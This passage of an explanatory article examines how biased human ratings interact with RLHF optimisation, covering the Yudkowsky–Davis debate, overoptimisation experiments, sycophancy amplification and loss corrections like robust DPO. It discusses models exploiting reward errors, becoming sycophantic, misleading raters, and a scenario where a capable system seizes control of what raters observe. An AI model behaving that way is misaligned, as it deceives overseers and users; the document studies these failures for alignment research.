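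These participants were not raters, however. Nobody asked them to check facts or paid them for accuracy, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. The discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes and concerned political opinions, where there is often no right answer. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study more closely resemble working raters, and a weaker model misled them even though they had a financial reason to be accurate. Neither study measures trained raters' ability to judge the factual answers of 2026 models.

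The AI's average effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, five to ten months later. This fading would do little to protect raters, because they record their judgments immediately, while an argument's effect is strongest.

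## Whether stronger optimisation makes rater errors worse

If raters approve a persuasive wrong answer slightly too often, weak optimisation makes that answer only slightly more common. People disagree about what happens under much stronger optimisation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects strong optimisation for human ratings to be fatal. He argues this in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to think that advanced AI will kill everyone. He writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that predicts ratings perfectly must also predict the errors, and a system that maximises ratings will favour the cases where people wrongly give high ones. Eli Tyre and John Wentworth quote and debate the item in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*.

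Zack Davis put the opposing case in a fictional dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Simplicia points out that neural networks learn well from data with mostly wrong labels. She asks why biased ratings should then lead to death rather than a small loss of performance.

The optimist's evidence concerns errors that leave the right answer with more support than any wrong one, while Yudkowsky is concerned with cases where most raters choose the wrong answer. The two sides also assume different amounts of optimisation. Yudkowsky's argument is about a perfect maximiser, and Davis's is about training that stays close to an existing language model.

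### Raters R and L under harder training

Raters R and L, who are equally accurate, show why the kind of error matters. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question, a short right one and a long wrong one, and starts by giving each half the time. If a rater prefers the wrong answer with probability P, and the reward model fits the rater's choices exactly, training at strength β leaves these odds of a wrong answer:

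odds of a wrong answer = [P / (1 − P)]^β

P is 0.30 for R, whose errors are random, and 0.55 for L, who favours length. The last two columns of the table add questions where the long answer is right, and L errs on these only 5% of the time.

| β | Wrong answers, rater R | Wrong answers, rater L, right answer short | Wrong answers, rater L, right answer long | Wrong answers, rater L, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
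| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 73% | almost 0% | 37% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 98% | almost 0% | 49% |

At β = 1 the policy copies the rater, so R and L both produce a model that is wrong 30% of the time on the equal mix. Stronger optimisation amplifies the rater's preferences. This corrects R's mistakes, because R prefers the right answer on every kind of question. But L slightly prefers the wrong answer on questions with a short right answer, so the model comes to give the wrong answer to those questions almost every time.

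On the equal mix, L's policy improves until β reaches about 1.4, at which point 29% of its answers are wrong, and then gets worse. The reward model in this example has learned L's preferences perfectly, so the decline comes entirely from the rater.

On questions with short right answers, L would prefer the policy trained at β = 20 to the starting model about 52% of the time, even though training had reduced accuracy from 50% to 2%.

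### What networks learn from wrong labels

The optimist's evidence comes from a 2017 experiment in which David Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks still performed well with twenty random labels for every correct one. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, every 21 labels for a picture of a 3 will include, on average, three labels of "3" and two of each other digit. About 86% of the labels are wrong, but the right one is still the most common.

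A network that outputs its single most likely digit behaves like a policy trained with a very large β, because it gives a definite answer even when one label is only slightly more common than the others. It should therefore fail when a wrong label is more common than the right one. Wentworth pointed out that the experiment included a test close to this. When the researchers made one wrong digit as common in the labels as the right one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%.

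One participant in the forum discussion saw the experiment as evidence against Yudkowsky's argument. They argued that labelling many 1s as 7s is a simple, predictable error, and that it did little harm until it affected about half of the labels. They also noted that accuracy began to decline earlier than Wentworth's explanation implied. Another participant suggested that the networks had too little data to average out all the noise. Neither point covers the case that Yudkowsky's argument is about, in which most labels of some kind are wrong.

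Another commenter gave the example of two decks of cards, one with 0 on every card and the other with 1. If a third of the cards are swapped between the decks at random, a predictor can't learn which ones were swapped, so the best prediction for every card in the first deck is still 0, which is right for the whole original deck. If every third card is swapped instead, the error rate is the same, but a good predictor will learn the pattern and get a third of the original deck wrong.

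More recent evidence is harder to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, to simulate people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wentworth estimated from their charts that, in one typical case, the weak model got 40% of questions wrong and the strong model repeated about 70% of those errors. If so, the strong model got 34% of all questions wrong, including 28% where it repeated the weak model's error.

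Another participant replied that the strong model would have got some of those questions wrong even with perfect labels, because hard questions are hard for both models. The 28-point figure is therefore an upper limit on the harm from copying. Stronger models also repeated fewer of the weak model's errors, which supports the optimist's view. But the same participant noted that the strong model copied many more errors when they were easy to predict. Raters' preference for long or confident answers is probably easy to predict.

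### How wrong a reward can safely be

Tyre asks Wentworth why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth answers that it need not be, because an approximation is safe if it is roughly right everywhere. In Wentworth's view, the danger comes from situations where ratings are far from what people want.

If the reward is never more than C points away from an answer's true quality, the answer with the highest reward can be at most 2C points worse than the best answer. This is because the reward can be C points too high for the first and C points too low for the second. The limit holds however strongly training optimises the reward.

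This guarantee is useful only when answers differ in quality by more than the loss it permits. L's reward model adds 1.57 points for length. After subtracting a constant from every score, which doesn't affect training, the reward is always within 0.785 points of the value L puts on correctness. The loss is therefore at most twice that, or 1.57 points. But a right answer is worth only 1.37 points more than a wrong one, so a policy that is always wrong would still satisfy the guarantee.

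Tyre gives an everyday example. At 20 he decided to maximise the number of pages he read each day, so he moved to lighter, easier books. Page count had always been an imperfect measure, and trying to maximise it was enough to cause the problem, even without a strange new situation.

Ratings can also be poor measures of the rater's own experience. Wentworth describes a day at a theme park where queues take up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memories. A visitor who rates the day afterwards will rate it more highly than their experience at the time would justify.

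Tyre's best counterargument is that a very large and varied set of examples might leave a system no important way to misunderstand what people value. The system might still differ from us, but only on points we don't mind. Wentworth doubts this would be enough. He thinks an AI could well learn a human-like concept of happiness, but that training on ratings would teach it to pursue high ratings instead. Neither cites an experiment that would settle this.

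### Overoptimisation in experiments

Overoptimisation happens when training keeps raising the reward while true quality falls. The standard study of it is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

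The proxy scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (u − v × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and u and v are constants fitted to each proxy. The score peaks at d = u/(2v) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve with a slower decline. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. Larger policies gained less from the training but did not overoptimise noticeably more.

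These experiments provide little evidence about raters' errors, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The decline came from proxies that failed to match those labels on unfamiliar answers. Any bias the gold model had learned from people would have counted as quality.

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work has a similar limitation. As the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, human raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Some of the worst summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Davis's optimist is encouraged that researchers could see the problem and study it. Wentworth objects that raters also judged the final summaries, so the experiment could reveal only failures that raters notice. It could not have detected, for example, answers that raters like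 for their detailed citations but don't have time to check.

Overoptimisation still happens with newer methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, where Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that quality sometimes began to fall before training had completed one pass through the data. In Plesner and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the weaker AI judge's scores likewise kept rising while the programs got worse, as measured by unit tests independent of the judge. No comparable experiment has trained a policy on human ratings with a known bias, at several strengths of optimisation, and checked the results against correct answers.

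### Rare answers with very high rewards

Strong optimisation can also reverse a trend that looked safe under weak optimisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves this with a simple case in which a few answers have extreme rewards. The following numbers are invented but have the same structure.

A user states a false belief, and half of the starting model's answers agree with it. Every answer that corrects the user scores 1. Of the answers that agree, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5, perhaps because they combine agreement with an unusually moving style. Agreeing answers average only 0.05, so weak optimisation reduces agreement, from 50% to 40% at β = 0.5. Agreement then rises to 48% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 2. Nearly all of that 97% comes from the answers that score 5, because at β = 2 their four-point lead over correcting answers multiplies their relative odds by almost 3,000. A developer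 who had tested only up to β = 0.5 would have expected stronger optimisation to reduce sycophancy further.

Best-of-N is less sensitive to extreme scores because it uses only their order, and it can make an answer at most N times as common. In the same example, agreement falls to about 8% with 16 samples, then rises to 27% with 64 and 99% with 1,000. These percentages would be the same if the rare answers scored 1.1 instead of 5.

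A high enough reward will outweigh the penalty for moving away from the starting model, although Davis's optimist expects that penalty to prevent such extremes. Making a model always give an answer that it originally gave once in a million times moves it 13.8 units of KL divergence from the starting model. With β at 3, the reward outweighs the penalty for this change if the answer scores more than 4.6 points above the alternatives. Davis's pessimist adds that the starting model learned from the internet, where threats and promises are common, so staying close to that model does not rule them out.

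Whether the KL penalty works at all depends on how quickly extreme reward errors become rare. If errors are light-tailed, the chance of an error larger than t falls at least exponentially as t grows. With a chance of e^(−t), for example, raising the average reward by 1,000 points through such errors would require about 1,000 units of KL divergence, and larger gains would require proportionally more.

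Heavy-tailed errors become rare more slowly than that. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so that one answer in a trillion is overrated by at least a million points. A policy could draw one answer in a thousand from this group and leave the rest unchanged. Its average reward would rise by at least 1,000 points, but the penalty would be only 0.02 units. Quality would be almost the same as before training, because 999 answers in 1,000 would be the same. The usual formula for the trained policy does not apply here, because it requires Z(x) to be finite, which Shapira and colleagues assume.

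Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They also proved that loosening the penalty improves true quality if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The errors they found in existing reward models were consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about the penalty, but the second proof doesn't cover a bias like L's, which is not independent of quality when wrong answers tend to be longer.

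Human comparisons are also unlikely to produce very large rewards. With a flip rate of 0.1, for instance, the rewards for any two answers can differ by at most 2.2 points. A reward model that scores two similar answers 20 points apart is probably extrapolating beyond its data, and better raters alone would not fix that.

### When the policy moves away from what raters saw

Training changes the policy's answers, and so changes which rating errors matter. Shapira and colleagues show that, at any value of β, a small further increase makes a behaviour more common if answers with that behaviour earn a higher average reward than answers without it. The averages are taken over the answers the policy gives at that value of β, not over the starting model's answers. An accurate test of the raters or the reward model before training can therefore go out of date.

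Discrimination can fall even if the rater stays the same, as in the earlier example of polished fabrications. A reward model can also become less accurate because the policy's new answers no longer resemble the ones the reward model learned from.

Raters may also become more lenient once most answers are good, just as people who search for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage scans, miss it more often than people who see it frequently. Suppose a rater with a d-prime of 1.68 starts by approving 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, so J is 0.6. If the rater becomes lenient enough to approve half of the bad answers, then with the same d-prime they will approve 95% of good ones, and J falls to 0.45. Raters who see the same mixture of answers may all become lenient together, so a larger panel would not solve the problem. Direct comparisons between answers should be less vulnerable,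 since the rater has no cut-off to move.

Developers often respond by collecting new ratings on the current policy's answers and updating the reward model. This works well for errors that raters can see. If a reward model gives high scores to summaries that end in "pls halp", raters will reject those summaries and the next reward model will score them lower.

Fresh ratings do not correct errors that raters share, such as L's preference for length. Tyre suggests that repeated feedback can make the problem worse, because each round discourages the misleading answers that raters catch and rewards the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are harder to detect. He concluded that with a fixed set of ratings, the policy would exploit the reward model's errors instead.

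Repeated rounds of training can also weaken the penalty. Suppose a developer trains with L's ratings at a low β of 1 and measures the penalty in each new round from the previous round's model. Each round multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 0.55/0.45, so after 20 rounds 98% of the answers are wrong, the same as after one round at β = 20. If the developer always measures the penalty from the original model, the share of wrong answers stays at 55%, but the policy has less room to improve on other questions.

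### How much of each argument holds

Davis's side is right that a high error rate does not by itself make strong optimisation dangerous. The digit experiment, the earlier noise experiments and the calculation for R all support this. Stronger optimisation can produce a very accurate policy from mediocre ratings if raters favour the right answer by a clear margin on each kind of question and the reward model is also reliable on the answers that training produces.

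The evidence does not support extending this to all rater errors. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the wording was assertive, and in one setup Wen and colleagues' evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained. When raters favour the wrong answer to some kind of question, more optimisation makes the model worse on it, and the raters' approval will not reveal the decline. Yudkowsky and Wentworth are right about this, and the damage does not require a perfect maximiser, since in L's case it begins with the lightest training.

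The claim that the result would be fatal needs further assumptions. A model that gives long wrong answers is a bad product, but the loss is limited to the questions people ask it. In the worse outcome Tyre describes, a highly capable system that cared only about how things look to its raters might take control of whatever they observe. As a reason for doubt, he says that training on ratings rewards a mixture of looking good and being good, and that the second part may count against such plans. Davis's optimist argues that training strengthens behaviour that has earned reward in the past, which is different from creating a system that searches for ways to get more. None of the experiments on raters tests which view is right for systems much more capable than those studied.

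Yudkowsky also limits his claim in the introduction to the list, where he says that nothing on it is impossible to solve in principle. He says MIRI is concerned about problems that people are not on course to solve in time, on the first attempt where failure would be fatal. Ordinary engineering depends on noticing a failure and trying again. Shared rater errors make even small failures harder to notice, so developers have a practical reason to check models against something other than their raters' approval.

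## Correcting ratings after they are collected

Developers who suspect errors in their ratings can combine several raters' judgments, change the training loss, discard suspicious ratings or adjust the reward. Most of these methods reduce random error, but correcting a feature bias that most raters share requires information from outside the ratings.

Response bias rarely needs its own correction method. Shuffling the order of the answers turns a rater's habit of favoring one position into random error, which the methods for random error can then handle. When raters score each answer separately, developers can use the rater-severity models described earlier.

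| Method | Random error | Feature bias that most raters share | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Reduces it | Can strengthen it | That raters beat chance on every kind of pair |
| Loss corrected for flips | Corrects it on average | Can strengthen it | The flip rate, which must be the same for all pairs |
| Symmetric loss | Keeps the right order of answers | No effect, or strengthens it | That errors affect fewer than half of the labels on every kind of pair |
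| Filtering | Removes some of it | Can strengthen it | Roughly what share of ratings is wrong |
| Agreement penalty | No effect | Corrects agreement only | Which user beliefs are false, and which answers agree with them |
| Length control | No effect | Corrects length only | How much raters favour length when quality is equal |
| Trusted labels | Reduces it | Corrects it if the trusted labels are free of it | Accurate labels for a representative sample |

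### Voting among raters

If five raters judge a pair independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three (34.6%), exactly four (25.9%) or all five (7.8%) are right. With 25 such raters, the majority would be right about 85% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

When a shared bias makes each rater right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic gives a correct majority in 32% of pairs with five raters and in 15% with 25. This is why a large panel of raters like L does worse than one such rater alone.

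Voting can also exaggerate real differences of opinion. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a majority vote of five raters favours A 68% of the time. A reward model trained on the votes would learn a gap of 0.77 points between A and B instead of 0.41.

Voting is also not always the best use of raters' time. By the earlier formula for the effect of noise, raters who are 60% accurate need to label about 25 different pairs to provide as much evidence as one error-free label. If five raters vote on each pair, the same evidence takes seven or eight verdicts, or about 38 individual ratings, because a vote discards the difference between a 3–2 split and a unanimous choice.

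When raters differ in skill, a simple majority vote can be less accurate than the best rater alone. One rater who is right 80% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time will reach a correct majority 74% of the time. Weighting each vote by the log odds that the rater is right would let the best rater decide every pair, raising accuracy to 80%. But a developer needs an answer key, or a statistical model with its own assumptions, to estimate those weights.

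### A loss that allows for flipped labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for random flips in the training loss. They start from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which treats the policy's change from the starting model as a reward. For a labelled pair, the gap in this reward is

m = (1/β) × (log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

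The ordinary loss is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), which is small when the policy agrees with the label. Swapping the two answers changes m to −m. The robust loss subtracts part of the loss for the swapped label:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × ℓ(m) − ε × ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, let a be the loss on the correct label and b the loss on the reversed one. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the top line of the formula equals (1 − ε)a − εb. With probability ε the label is reversed, and the top line equals (1 − ε)b − εa. On average, the two b terms cancel, leaving

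[(1 − ε)² − ε²] × a = (1 − 2ε) × a

Dividing by 1 − 2ε therefore gives a, the loss that a correct label would have produced. The subtraction corrects for label errors, while the division only restores the scale and doesn't change which policy has the lowest loss. For comparisons, 1 − 2ε is also the value of J when careful raters would always choose the better answer. The formula is undefined at ε = 0.5 because 1 − 2ε is then zero.

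For example, if the flip rate is 0.2 and the policy ranks a pair correctly by two points, the ordinary loss is 0.13 when the label is correct and 2.13 when it is reversed. The robust loss is −0.54 when the label is correct and 2.79 when it is reversed. When 80% of the labels are correct, the robust loss averages 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss on a correct label.

A drawback of this correction is that robust DPO makes larger updates than ordinary DPO on every pair, including those with reversed labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as training on clean labels to reach the same guarantee, which matches the earlier formula for the effect of noise.

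Label smoothing, a more cautious alternative, adds the swapped loss instead of subtracting it. This discourages the policy from fitting any label too confidently, but it also shrinks preferences further toward 50%. With a flip rate of 0.1, a true preference of 80% appears as 74% in the labels. Label smoothing at the same rate would fit 69%, while the robust loss would recover 80%.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

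The robust loss needs a value for ε, which developers seldom know. If the true rate is ε and the developer enters e, the fitted preference becomes

½ + [(1 − 2ε) / (1 − 2e)] × (p − ½)

where p is the true preference. The next table applies this formula to labels with a true flip rate of 0.1.

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted value for a 60% preference | Fitted value for an 80% preference | Fitted value for a 99% preference |
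|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 74% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 90% | No limit |
| 0.3 | 70% | No limit | No limit |

The reward gap has no limit when the formula requires a preference above 100%. No gap can produce such a preference, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and training keeps pushing the two answers' rewards apart. Guessing too low a rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while guessing too high can make training unstable. The order of the answers stays correct in either case if both rates are below one half.

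The same instability can arise when the assumed rate is right. Most datasets have one label per pair, and a flexible model may memorise each label instead of learning from similar pairs. Under the ordinary loss, the push to separate two answers fades as the gap between them grows. The robust loss adds a constant push of ε/(1 − 2ε). When the flip rate ε is 0.4, this added push is 2, whereas the push from the ordinary loss never exceeds 1.

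If the flip rate varies between pairs, correcting with a single rate overcorrects the easy pairs and undercorrects the hard ones. Suppose half of the pairs are easy and have no flips, the other half are hard and have a flip rate of 0.3, and the developer enters the average, 0.15. If the true preference is 90%, the correction keeps pushing the estimate toward 100% on the easy pairs but gives 73% on the hard ones.

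Raters R and L are both wrong in 30% of pairs. Correcting with an error rate of 0.30 is exactly right for R, but it strengthens L's bias. L prefers long wrong answers to short right ones 55% of the time, and the correction raises this to 62.5% because it treats the bias as a real preference weakened by noise.

### Results for robust DPO

In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward and kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. After they flipped 40% of the labels, the average reward was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.99 for robust DPO. Ordinary DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. When they applied the same correction to a separate reward model, the policy trained on it scored 0.94, compared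 with 0.78 without the correction.

They also trained on the human labels in HH-RLHF without adding any flips. They tried assumed error rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 worked best. With GPT-4 as judge, robust DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing. This is some evidence that the method helps with real ratings. But the true error rate was unknown, and the gain may have come from robust DPO's larger updates, which it makes whether or not labels are wrong.

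In a later comparison, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage. They trained Llama 3.2 3B separately on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and 20,000 from UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a language model. They gave robust DPO the exact rate of the label flips they had added. They then measured how often GPT-4o mini judged each trained model's responses more helpful than reference responses.

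| Win rate | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% added | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

One possible reason is that training was too short for the correction to have much effect. While all the gaps are still small, the robust loss increases the gradient from every pair by about the same factor, and common training software largely cancels such a uniform change.

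### Losses that do not need the flip rate

The sigmoid loss in the last row belongs to a family that Nishimori and colleagues recommend because it works without a known flip rate. A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and for the reversed label always add up to the same constant K:

ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K

If ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K for every m, then flipping labels at rate ε gives an average loss of (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK. The factor 1 − 2ε is positive when ε is below 1/2, so the model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones. For the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), K is 1.

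Symmetric losses recover which of two answers is better but not by how much. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough to improve on the starting model, given unlimited data, although it isn't enough to find the best policy.

The sigmoid loss also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. If the model scores an answer five points above the one the rater chose, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.99 under the ordinary loss and 0.007 under the sigmoid loss. This helps when the rater misclicked, but when the model is confidently wrong, the rater's correction has almost no effect.

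Nishimori and colleagues extend their proof to raters who make more errors in one direction than the other, such as those who favour the first answer. Their example is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's. The proof doesn't cover that annotator, because it requires error rates below 50%, and the annotator is wrong every time GPT-3.5's response is better.

In the results above, the sigmoid loss beat ordinary DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback when 40% of the labels were deliberately flipped. More than half of each lead was present without the added flips. The original labels also contain errors, so the sigmoid loss may have led there partly because it tolerates real noise, but it may also suit these tasks better. A test on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was the better one, separates the two explanations more clearly. Without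 flips, the sigmoid loss ranked 91% of pairs correctly and the ordinary loss 90%. With 40% of labels flipped, they ranked 69% and 58% correctly.

### Filtering and the noise in public datasets

Another approach is to find the wrong ratings and leave them out. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* does this by comparing each rating with the reward model's predictions for similar answers. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between a rating and a prediction is the difference in meaning between their two answers plus the disagreement between the rating and the prediction. The developer matches only a share κ of the data, so the ratings with the largest mismatch drop out. The method works best when κ is close to the share of correct ratings.

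To choose κ, the paper estimates the noise with Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels that look wrong given a model's predictions. It gives these estimates for five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of ratings | Ratings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
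| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These figures measure how hard the ratings are to predict, not how many are wrong. If every rater always chose the longer answer, the ratings would be easy to predict and Cleanlab would flag almost none of them. A low figure therefore doesn't rule out a shared bias. A high figure may come from close calls or real disagreement, and no one checked the flagged ratings by hand.

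Such estimates are uncertain, as those for HH-RLHF show. Wu put the share of wrong labels at 10% to 15%, and Chowdhury and colleagues got their best results by assuming 10%. The Cleanlab analysis counts 321,600 samples, twice the number of pairs, which suggests that it scored each response separately. Cleanlab might then flag a mediocre response that was labeled good only because it beat a terrible one. The choice of estimate matters because, if the true flip rate were 0.10 and a developer entered 0.39 in the robust loss, training would strengthen any preference above about 64% without limit.

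The paper tested its filter on the three datasets with the lowest estimates, after flipping 20% of the labels at random. On HelpSteer, the reward model's mean squared error against the original labels fell from 0.083 to 0.063, compared with 0.066 for the best alternatives. A language model trained on the filtered PKU-SafeRLHF ratings answered slightly more safely, scoring 74.5% instead of 72.7% on one test of harmful requests. The paper reports no results for HH-RLHF or SHP, where the filter seems most needed.

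According to the paper, filtering may fail when errors follow a pattern that looks like a real preference. For example, when the right answer is short, L chooses it 45% of the time, so L's correct ratings are the minority in these cases. A filter that removes ratings out of line with similar cases may discard the correct ratings and keep the errors.

### Penalising agreement

If a developer knows which feature raters overvalue, subtracting it from the reward is more direct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives such a correction for agreement with false beliefs. Let A(x, y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the belief expressed in prompt x, and 0 otherwise. For prompts that express a false belief, the corrected reward is

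r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y)

λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × log(M₁ / M₀)

M₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. This penalty is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. Among the policies that meet that condition, it gives the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would have produced without the penalty.

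If every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correcting one, the penalty λ is 0.5. When rewards vary, λ also depends on β. In the earlier example, where a few agreeing answers have very high rewards, λ is 0 at β = 1 and 1.70 at β = 2. A penalty tuned under weak optimisation can therefore be far too small under stronger optimisation.

The condition applies only to increases in sycophancy, so a model that agrees with false beliefs 40% of the time before training may still do so afterwards. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their models was present before preference training, and this penalty would not remove it.

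Calculating λ separately for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the values may not carry over to new prompts. The paper therefore also offers a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty prevents agreement from rising on average, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement, because missing even a small share of agreeing answers can undo the correction. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with a false belief, agreeing answers score one point more, and β is 5. Without a penalty, training raises agreement to 99%. With a perfect detector and a λ of 1, agreement stays at 50%. If the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, agreement rises to 94%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are of the kind the detector misses. Raising λ would not make those answers less common,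 because the penalty never applies to them.

Such gaps are likely because an answer can endorse a belief through its framing without saying the user is right. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false, since penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N sampling then selected fewer sycophantic answers. No one has tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the other benefits of training than a cruder one.

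### Controlling for length

Length is easier to detect than agreement, but the right size of the correction is harder to find. L's fitted reward adds 1.57 points for a long answer and 1.37 for a correct one. Subtracting 1.57 points from every long answer would leave a reward for correctness alone, but calculating that number requires an answer key.

Without an answer key, a developer sees only that L chooses the longer answer in 75% of pairs. Converting that rate to a reward gap gives a length penalty of 1.10 points, which leaves a preference of 0.47 points for longer answers. If the right answer were longer in 80% of pairs, L would choose the longer one 87% of the time and the penalty would be 1.90 points. L's bias would be the same, but the penalty would also remove credit that long answers earned by being right, so the corrected reward would undervalue them by 0.33 points.

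Balancing a dataset so that longer and shorter answers win equally often creates the same problem. Reducing the weight of the pairs in which L chose the longer answer until they count as much as the pairs in which L chose the shorter one has the same effect on the reward as subtracting 1.10 or 1.90 points. Fein and colleagues suspected overcorrection in several newer reward models, and this kind of balancing may be the cause.

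Training only on pairs of equal-length responses may also leave a length bias in the reward model. Such pairs provide no evidence about length, so the model may keep a preference it acquired in earlier training.

### Combining trusted labels with biased ones

A small set of trusted labels can reveal a bias that the developer has not specified in advance. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 100 pairs, the judge picks the longer answer 72% of the time and experts pick it 55% of the time. The judge therefore picks the longer answer 17 percentage points too often, and subtracting this from 70% gives a better estimate of 53% for the large set.

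*ABC-Align* applies this idea to each training update. It calculates the update that the expert labels would give on the small set (E), the update that the judge's labels would give on the same set (J₁), and the update that the judge's labels would give on the large set (J₂). It then combines them:

update = a × E + b × J₂ + (1 − a − b) × J₁

Earlier methods fix a at 1, which removes the judge's bias on average. But the correction then depends on a few expert labels, and its random error cannot fall below a floor, however many pairs the judge labels. ABC-Align allows a to be smaller, accepting some bias in return for less random error. With a very large set of judge labels, the best choice is

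a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here n is the number of expert labels, B is the size of the judge's bias, and S is the part of the variation in the expert-label updates that the judge's labels cannot predict. If B² equals S/n, a is 0.5, and with nine times as many expert labels, a rises to 0.9. The judge's labels get all the weight when the judge has no bias, and serve only to reduce random error when the judge is badly biased.

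The method estimates these quantities during training, so the developer doesn't have to supply them. The expert labels must be accurate and must come from the same mix of prompts as the other labels. If the experts share the judge's preference for long answers, the two sets of labels will agree and the method won't correct that bias.

*ABC-Align* treats human labels as correct and AI labels as biased. The formula would work equally well with a trusted set of careful expert reviews and a large set of hurried crowdworkers' ratings, but the paper does not study that case. Its largest preference experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose own labels come from an AI system.

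### Simulated flips and real errors

Chowdhury and colleagues, Nishimori and colleagues and the optimal-transport paper all rely mainly on randomly flipped labels for their tests. The first two methods assume random flips at a fixed rate, so success in these tests confirms that the mathematics works in practice, but it is little evidence of whether human errors are similar enough to random flips for the methods to help. Nishimori and colleagues note that people probably mislabel similar responses more often than clearly different ones, which their theory does not allow for.

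Human ratings also contain errors before researchers add any flips. If Wu's estimate for HH-RLHF is right, adding 40% random flips would bring the total error rate to 42% or 43%. Nishimori and colleagues gave robust DPO the exact rate of added flips, which would then have been slightly too low.

Robust DPO has been tested only once on human ratings without artificially flipped labels. In that test, the assumed flip rate was chosen by accuracy on other ratings from the same dataset, which cannot reveal a bias that the raters share. AI judges determined the win rates, and they may have the same bias.

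A better test would use existing ratings from ordinary raters. Experts with enough time and evidence would judge a random sample of the rated pairs, and researchers would train models on the ratings with and without each correction. The experts' labels would show how much of the lost accuracy each correction recovers, and whether it recovers any on pairs where most raters chose the wrong answer. Zhu and Kang's review of 600 human-written database queries shows that this kind of checking is feasible, at least where experts can agree on the right answer.

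## Helping raters tell good outputs from bad

Correcting ratings after they are collected can't supply knowledge that the raters lacked. Developers can instead try to improve raters' judgments by giving them more time, better information or narrower questions, or by having an AI model point out possible mistakes. Each of these may also make raters stricter or more lenient, so counting the errors they catch doesn't show whether their discrimination has improved.

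### Time, pay and knowledge

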